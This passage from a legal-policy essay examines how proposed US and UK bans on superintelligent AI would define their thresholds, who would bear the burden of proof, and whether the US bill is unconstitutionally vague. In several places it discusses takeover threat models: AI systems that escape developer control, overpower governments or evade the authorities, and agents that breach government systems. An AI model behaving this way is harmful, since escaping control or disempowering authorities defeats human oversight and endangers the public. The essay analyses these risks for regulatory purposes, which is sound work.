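A ban on AI that exceeds human performance would have the same problem near its threshold. Suppose two laboratories independently compare a system with skilled practitioners, and each measures the difference with a typical error of 4 points. If the system is exactly as good as the practitioners, the laboratories will disagree half the time about which is better. If it is 10 points better, they will disagree only about 1 per cent of the time. Better tests would narrow the range in which laboratories often disagree, but not remove it.

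The burden of proof determines the outcome inside that zone. The table assumes the same measurement error and no other information about the system. It treats "clear and convincing" as 75 per cent certainty, although the law sets no number.

| | System measured 2 points below people | 2 points above | 6 points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it really exceeds people | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| Regulator must show that it probably exceeds them | Legal | Banned | Banned |
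| Regulator must be 75% sure that it exceeds them | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| Developer must be 75% sure that it does not | Banned | Banned | Banned |

If the regulator has to be 75 per cent sure, a system can measure almost 3 points above people and remain legal. If the developer has to be 75 per cent sure, its system must measure almost 3 points below people. Moving the burden of proof therefore shifts the effective threshold by more than 5 points without changing the definition of superintelligence. Legislators should consider who bears that burden as well as whether the definition says "match" or "exceed".

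They should also decide who may testify about human ability. Following *Kyocera*, they could require witnesses to have at least ordinary skill in the domain concerned, so that a software engineer could not testify about what radiologists can do. With twenty domains, each side might then need twenty experts. Many of the people who know most about a system will work for its developer, and excluding them would lose useful evidence. The law could let them testify about the system and have independent practitioners testify about human ability.

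Sequential unmasking would fit this arrangement well. A regulator could ask mathematicians how many of their colleagues would solve a given problem in a month, and record their answers before showing them the AI system's proof. The regulator could also give the problem to some of those colleagues, which a patent tribunal can't do with people from fifteen years ago.

Finally, the law could specify which observed facts count as evidence. Useful evidence might include skilled people's failed attempts at a task the system completed, provided they had the tools the law allows the human comparator. If hospitals replaced radiologists with the system, that would be weaker evidence, because they might have done so to save money. Patent tribunals discount an inventor's praise of her own work because it helps her case. A developer's boast that its model outperforms every lawyer would need careful treatment,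 because it may be exaggerated to attract customers but would count against the developer under a ban.

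## Where a superintelligence ban differs from a patent case

Patent law can tolerate a standard that works well only in clear cases, partly because little depends on any single decision. When a tribunal gets a close case wrong, a company pays licence fees it should not owe, or an inventor is denied a patent she deserved. Patent infringement is not a crime in the United States. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced would attach prison sentences to a comparison between people and machines, and it would have to work before any harm occurred. Both differences make patent law a weaker precedent. But a regulator can test real people instead of imagining a skilled person, which could make a ban's human comparator more reliable than patent law's.

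The bill's wording matters more now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, called for a ban on superintelligence, Tom's Hardware reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. President Trump could still veto the bill. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reported.

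### Errors that nobody can correct later

If the patent office grants a patent by mistake, a competitor can ask the office's board or a court to cancel it. People pay too much until it is cancelled. If the office wrongly refuses a patent, the applicant can appeal, and even if she loses, the public can still use the invention.

A regulator enforcing a superintelligence ban may not get a chance to correct a mistake. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that swarms of superintelligent systems could overpower governments and their security institutions. This is advocacy, since Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban. But if Miotti is right, the regulator can't wait for harm before withdrawing permission, because by then she may be unable to enforce the decision. She has to act on a forecast about a system that may not exist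 yet, whereas a patent tribunal has a written claim to examine.

Wrongly banning a safe system also does harm. A man who said he had terminal lung cancer replied to Ansari's social media post, asking her to reconsider because AI-powered medical research might save his life. One reply doesn't show how much research a ban would stop, but if a banned system would have led to a treatment two years sooner, repealing the ban later would not help the patients who died waiting.

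A ban could also have these drawbacks without preventing the harm, if developers abroad built the same system. The British government made a similar argument when it rejected a proposed emergency power to shut down AI systems. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, the Cabinet Office said that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The American and British bills both call for international agreements, which would reduce this problem if other countries signed and kept them.

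To compare the two kinds of error, let p be the probability that a system would cause a catastrophe, L the loss if it did, and C the loss from banning a harmless system. Banning the system has the lower expected loss if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means p is greater than C / (C + L).

- If the two losses are equal, the regulator should ban the system when p is above 50 per cent.
- If the catastrophe would be 99 times worse, she should ban it when p is above 1 per cent.
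- If it would be 99 times worse but the ban has only an even chance of preventing it, the figure rises to about 2 per cent.

The argument that somebody else will build the system therefore raises the threshold for a ban but doesn't defeat the case for one, unless the ban has almost no chance of working. The size of p matters more, and people disagree widely about it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to another article on Mondaq. His estimate covers AI as a whole, so the probability for any single system could be much lower.

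If a regulator refuses every system with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, 99 out of 100 refused systems will be harmless. Refusing them all may be reasonable to prevent the one catastrophe, but a 1 per cent risk is no basis for imprisoning the other 99 developers. Patent law doesn't have to separate refusal from punishment, because the only direct consequence of finding an invention obvious is that the inventor gets no patent.

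In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel reviewed 100 legal definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and found that most were inapplicable, vague or too broad. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator. Weitzel doubts that one definition can serve every purpose and proposes a framework for deciding when a definition should err towards covering too much or too little. This offers some support for using a broad definition to determine who needs permission to build a system and a narrower one to determine who has committed a crime.

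Legislators may be tempted to use the broad definition for both. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that once politicians see AI as a security issue, they become more willing to restrict it despite the economic costs. That willingness makes sense if the danger is real, but it doesn't clarify a vague definition.

### Prison terms and vague laws

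Under the American bill, people unaffiliated with a company and certain company decision-makers could spend up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, The Standard reports. A company could forfeit its assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". This would force the company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

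Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but a laboratory can identify plutonium with a physical test, and no equivalent test exists for "exceeds human cognitive performance".

American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague, because the Constitution guarantees due process. A criminal law has to let ordinary people know what it forbids, and it must not invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification. The law did not specify what counted as credible and reliable, which left the decision to each officer.

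*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to a superintelligence ban than a patent case is. A federal law imposed a minimum of 15 years in prison on people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony included any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Courts judged this by imagining an ordinary case of the crime and estimating how dangerous it was, rather than by looking at what the defendant had done. It was unclear how to estimate the risk of an imaginary crime and how much risk was enough, and the Supreme Court held that these two uncertainties together made the provision too vague.

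The human comparator in the American bill raises similar questions. A court would have to imagine a human, estimate how well that human performs, and decide how much better the system must be and in how many domains.

Two other parts of *Johnson* make patent law a poor model for a criminal ban. The Court held that a provision can be unconstitutionally vague even if some conduct clearly falls within it. It also treated courts' repeated failure to agree on the provision's meaning as evidence that it was vague. In *Graham*, by contrast, the Court expected judges to work out obviousness case by case.

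The usual reply comes from *Nash v. United States* (1913), in which company officers were criminally charged under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The Court had recently read the Act to forbid only undue restraints of trade, and the officers argued that nobody could know in advance which restraints a jury would consider undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that a person's fate often depends on correctly estimating "some matter of degree". For example, a man who causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous his act was. The Court upheld the law but overturned the convictions because of faulty jury instructions.

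*Nash* shows that words like "exceeds" and "most" don't automatically make a law too vague, even when the sentence is severe. But Holmes set a limit a year later in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914). Kentucky punished companies that combined to sell goods above their "real value", which its courts took to mean the price in a fair market without the combination. Holmes thought it was unfair to make sellers guess what buyers would have paid in a market that did not exist, and to indict them if they guessed wrong.

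The cases suggest that a jury may judge matters of degree about real events, but that a law risks being struck down if it makes the jury measure those events against something imaginary. *Johnson* made this distinction between the provision it struck down and laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A superintelligence ban that used a comparator like patent law's skilled person would require the jury to compare a real AI system with an imaginary person. If the ban instead named a group of people whom officials had tested, the jury would be comparing the system with real people.

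Judges often prefer to narrow a vague law rather than strike it down, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) when it confined a fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks. A court might likewise read the bill's definition of superintelligence to cover only systems that beat the best specialists in nearly every domain. The developer would then know what to avoid, but the ban would cover far fewer systems than its sponsors intended.

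The ban on precursor systems may be more vulnerable. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and gives six examples. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics. The first example is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Because the sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the models that leading laboratories are developing now.

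The objection to the wording is strong, because a program that schedules training runs automates part of AI research, and almost any technical improvement "could lead to" superintelligence eventually. However, a judge might read "automate" to mean doing the whole research process without people, and a press release isn't proof in court of what a model does.

Reason also objects that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so this standard makes the bill somewhat fairer by protecting an engineer who had no idea her system might break the law. It protects her less if she knows exactly what the system can do but not which human the law will compare it with.

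### Advance rulings

An agency could reduce this uncertainty by telling developers beforehand whether a system is legal. In antitrust law, a company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it, although the department reserves the right to act later.

The Supreme Court gave some weight to such procedures in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs, and one shop argued the rule was too vague. The Court upheld the rule, noting that a business can sometimes clarify a rule by asking officials. But the village imposed only fines, and the Court said it tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal ones.

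The American bill already includes a rudimentary form of advance ruling. According to Tom's Guide, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and approval before deploying them. A developer would know when to ask, because it can calculate whether a model meets the general threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The department would judge a plan before training, but the finished system might be much more capable than the plan predicted. The developer would need a ruling at several stages, and between rulings the law would have to protect it if it reported its results honestly. A group that trained a small but unexpectedly capable model might never have had a reason to ask for a ruling. The department would also need its own standard, because officials who could refuse permission whenever a system seemed superhuman to them would have much the same discretion as the police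 officers in *Kolender*.

Advance rulings would work best if Congress also changed what counts as the crime. It could punish people for training a large model without permission, ignoring a refusal or lying in an application. A jury would then decide whether the developer had permission and how much computation it used, which are ordinary questions of fact. The department would still have to compare the system with people, but if it made a mistake, the developer would lose its permission and could appeal.

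Patent law is a much better precedent for letting an expert office make a difficult judgment, with moderate consequences and review by a court, than for basing a prison sentence on the same judgment. Patent law offers little support for using the judgment that way, and some recent Supreme Court authority is against it.

### Testing people instead of imagining them

Patent tribunals can't test practitioners as they were on a past filing date, but AI evaluators can give today's practitioners and a current AI system the same task, and already do in some fields. This strengthens the case for using a human comparator in a ban, though the results also show how much the regulator would still have to decide.

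The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the benchmark ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 members of the public and kept those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The average test-taker scored about 60 per cent, but the foundation also reports a score of 100 per cent for the human panel as a whole.

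A system that scores 80 per cent exceeds the average test-taker but falls short of the panel. Both human scores come from real tests, so the test results don't determine which one a law should use. The panel's score is 100 per cent because the foundation left out any task that fewer than two people had solved. A system could match that score but never exceed it. A law that banned systems whose performance "exceeds" the panel's would need harder tasks, or would have to count speed or cost as part of performance.

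Human performance is least certain on long tasks, which are more like the work that a superintelligence might take over. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its task collection, as updated in January 2026, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

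A regulator would probably find it harder to recruit engineers than to pay them. Few good engineers will give up a month for a test, and those who do may not be typical. If three engineers each spend 160 hours on a task at $100 an hour, the regulator pays $48,000. A hundred such tasks would cost $4.8 million, which a federal department could afford.

A regulator should report both the share of people who finished a task and the time they took. If ten engineers start a month-long task and only four finish, the average time of those four makes the task look easier for people than it is.

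The regulator would also have to keep up with AI development. According to Reason, METR calculated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. If systems learn to do month-long projects while officials are still timing people on week-long ones, the tests won't show whether the systems exceed people. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, but much professional work starts with a vague request from a client.

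Even an incomplete measurement of human performance is better than patent law's description of a person with a degree and three years' experience. A developer can challenge how officials recruited the test-takers, which is more useful than having two experts argue about an imaginary engineer. A criminal ban should probably not rely on a human comparator in domains that officials have not tested.

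### The British definition

Britain's proposed ban, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, does not measure AI systems against a human. ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. According to Mondaq, it defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" as they carry out their functions.

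The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short case for new legislation, and the government does not support it (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Its second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems, so MPs probably did not debate the bill on 13 November.

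The British definition makes several of patent law's questions unnecessary. A regulator doesn't have to choose between an average adult and a specialist, list the domains or decide which software a practitioner may use. The definition is also closer to what worries the bill's supporters, since writing better poetry than anyone alive doesn't make a system a threat to the state.

The American bill uses both methods. It compares systems with humans, and it has a separate test for systems with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government", in the words of the press release in the Orlando Advocate. The three tests can give different answers for the same hypothetical system.

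| Imagined system | British definition | American comparison with humans | American disempowerment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can disable Britain's police and power networks, but does little else | Probably banned | Legal | Probably legal |
| Beats practitioners in 15 of 20 domains, but cannot get past basic computer security | Probably legal | Banned | Probably legal |
| Slightly worse than practitioners in every domain, but runs as a million coordinated copies | Depends on a forecast | Legal if officials test one copy | Depends on a forecast |

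The first system is not superintelligent in the usual sense, and Parliament might prefer to ban it under a computer security law. The third is dangerous because many copies of it coordinate, and comparing one person with one copy would not measure that danger.

The British definition still has a human comparator of another kind, because whether a system can circumvent the authorities depends on how capable the authorities are. If the police and security services improve their defences, perhaps with AI, a system that could have defeated them in 2026 may be unable to do so in 2028, and it becomes legal. The threshold therefore drifts upward, as it does in a ban whose human comparator may use new tools. The drift is easier to defend in the British case, because a system is less dangerous if the authorities can reliably stop it, whereas a practitioner who does better work with AI doesn't make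 the next AI system any safer.

The main weakness of the British definition is that it requires somebody to predict harm. Suppose two experts assess the same system. They agree that serious damage would require three events in sequence, and each expert estimates how likely each event is, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| The system escapes its developer's control | 50% | 80% |
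| It gains access to critical networks | 40% | 70% |
| The authorities fail to stop it in time | 20% | 60% |
| All three | 4% | 34% |

Neither expert's estimate is absurd, but the second puts the probability of serious damage more than eight times higher. The definition sets no probability threshold for deciding that a system "can" cause damage, so one official could ban a system that another would allow. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* quotes Sobel as saying of AI that "its impact is hard to accurately predict". He was arguing for wider AI legislation, but the remark also applies to his own definition.

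Evaluators can make some of these predictions more reliable by testing systems on simulated networks. If a system repeatedly breaks into a realistic copy of a police network, that is stronger evidence than an expert's opinion. Real incidents also help. Davies reports that AI agents have breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Those agents got around at least some official defences, but the British definition also requires that an AI be able to seriously damage national security, and breaching one government system may not show that.

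The American disempowerment test has a higher threshold, because harming one country's security is much easier than disempowering humanity. It is also harder to prove, since no evaluator can run a realistic simulation of the whole world. The phrase about the federal government makes the test more manageable, because overthrowing one government is enough to meet it. The sponsors' summary of 3 September also included "undermining" the American government, but the press release of 23 September left that word out. Removing it was sensible, because a propaganda program might undermine a government without being close to superintelligent.

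A federal court would probably find the disempowerment test vague for some of the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Johnson*. Jurors would have to imagine an attack on humanity, estimate how likely it was to succeed and decide what probability was "sufficient". British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, although they can declare it incompatible with human rights law.

The British bill deals more cautiously with systems that do not yet meet its definition. The government would monitor and restrict "precursors", which are resources and inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence. The American bill uses "precursor" to mean a trait of a system, and bans any system that has one. Officials can count chips or measure computation without predicting a catastrophe, so the British precursors would be easier to identify. The government would still have to decide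 how much of each input is dangerous, and better algorithms would reduce that amount over time.
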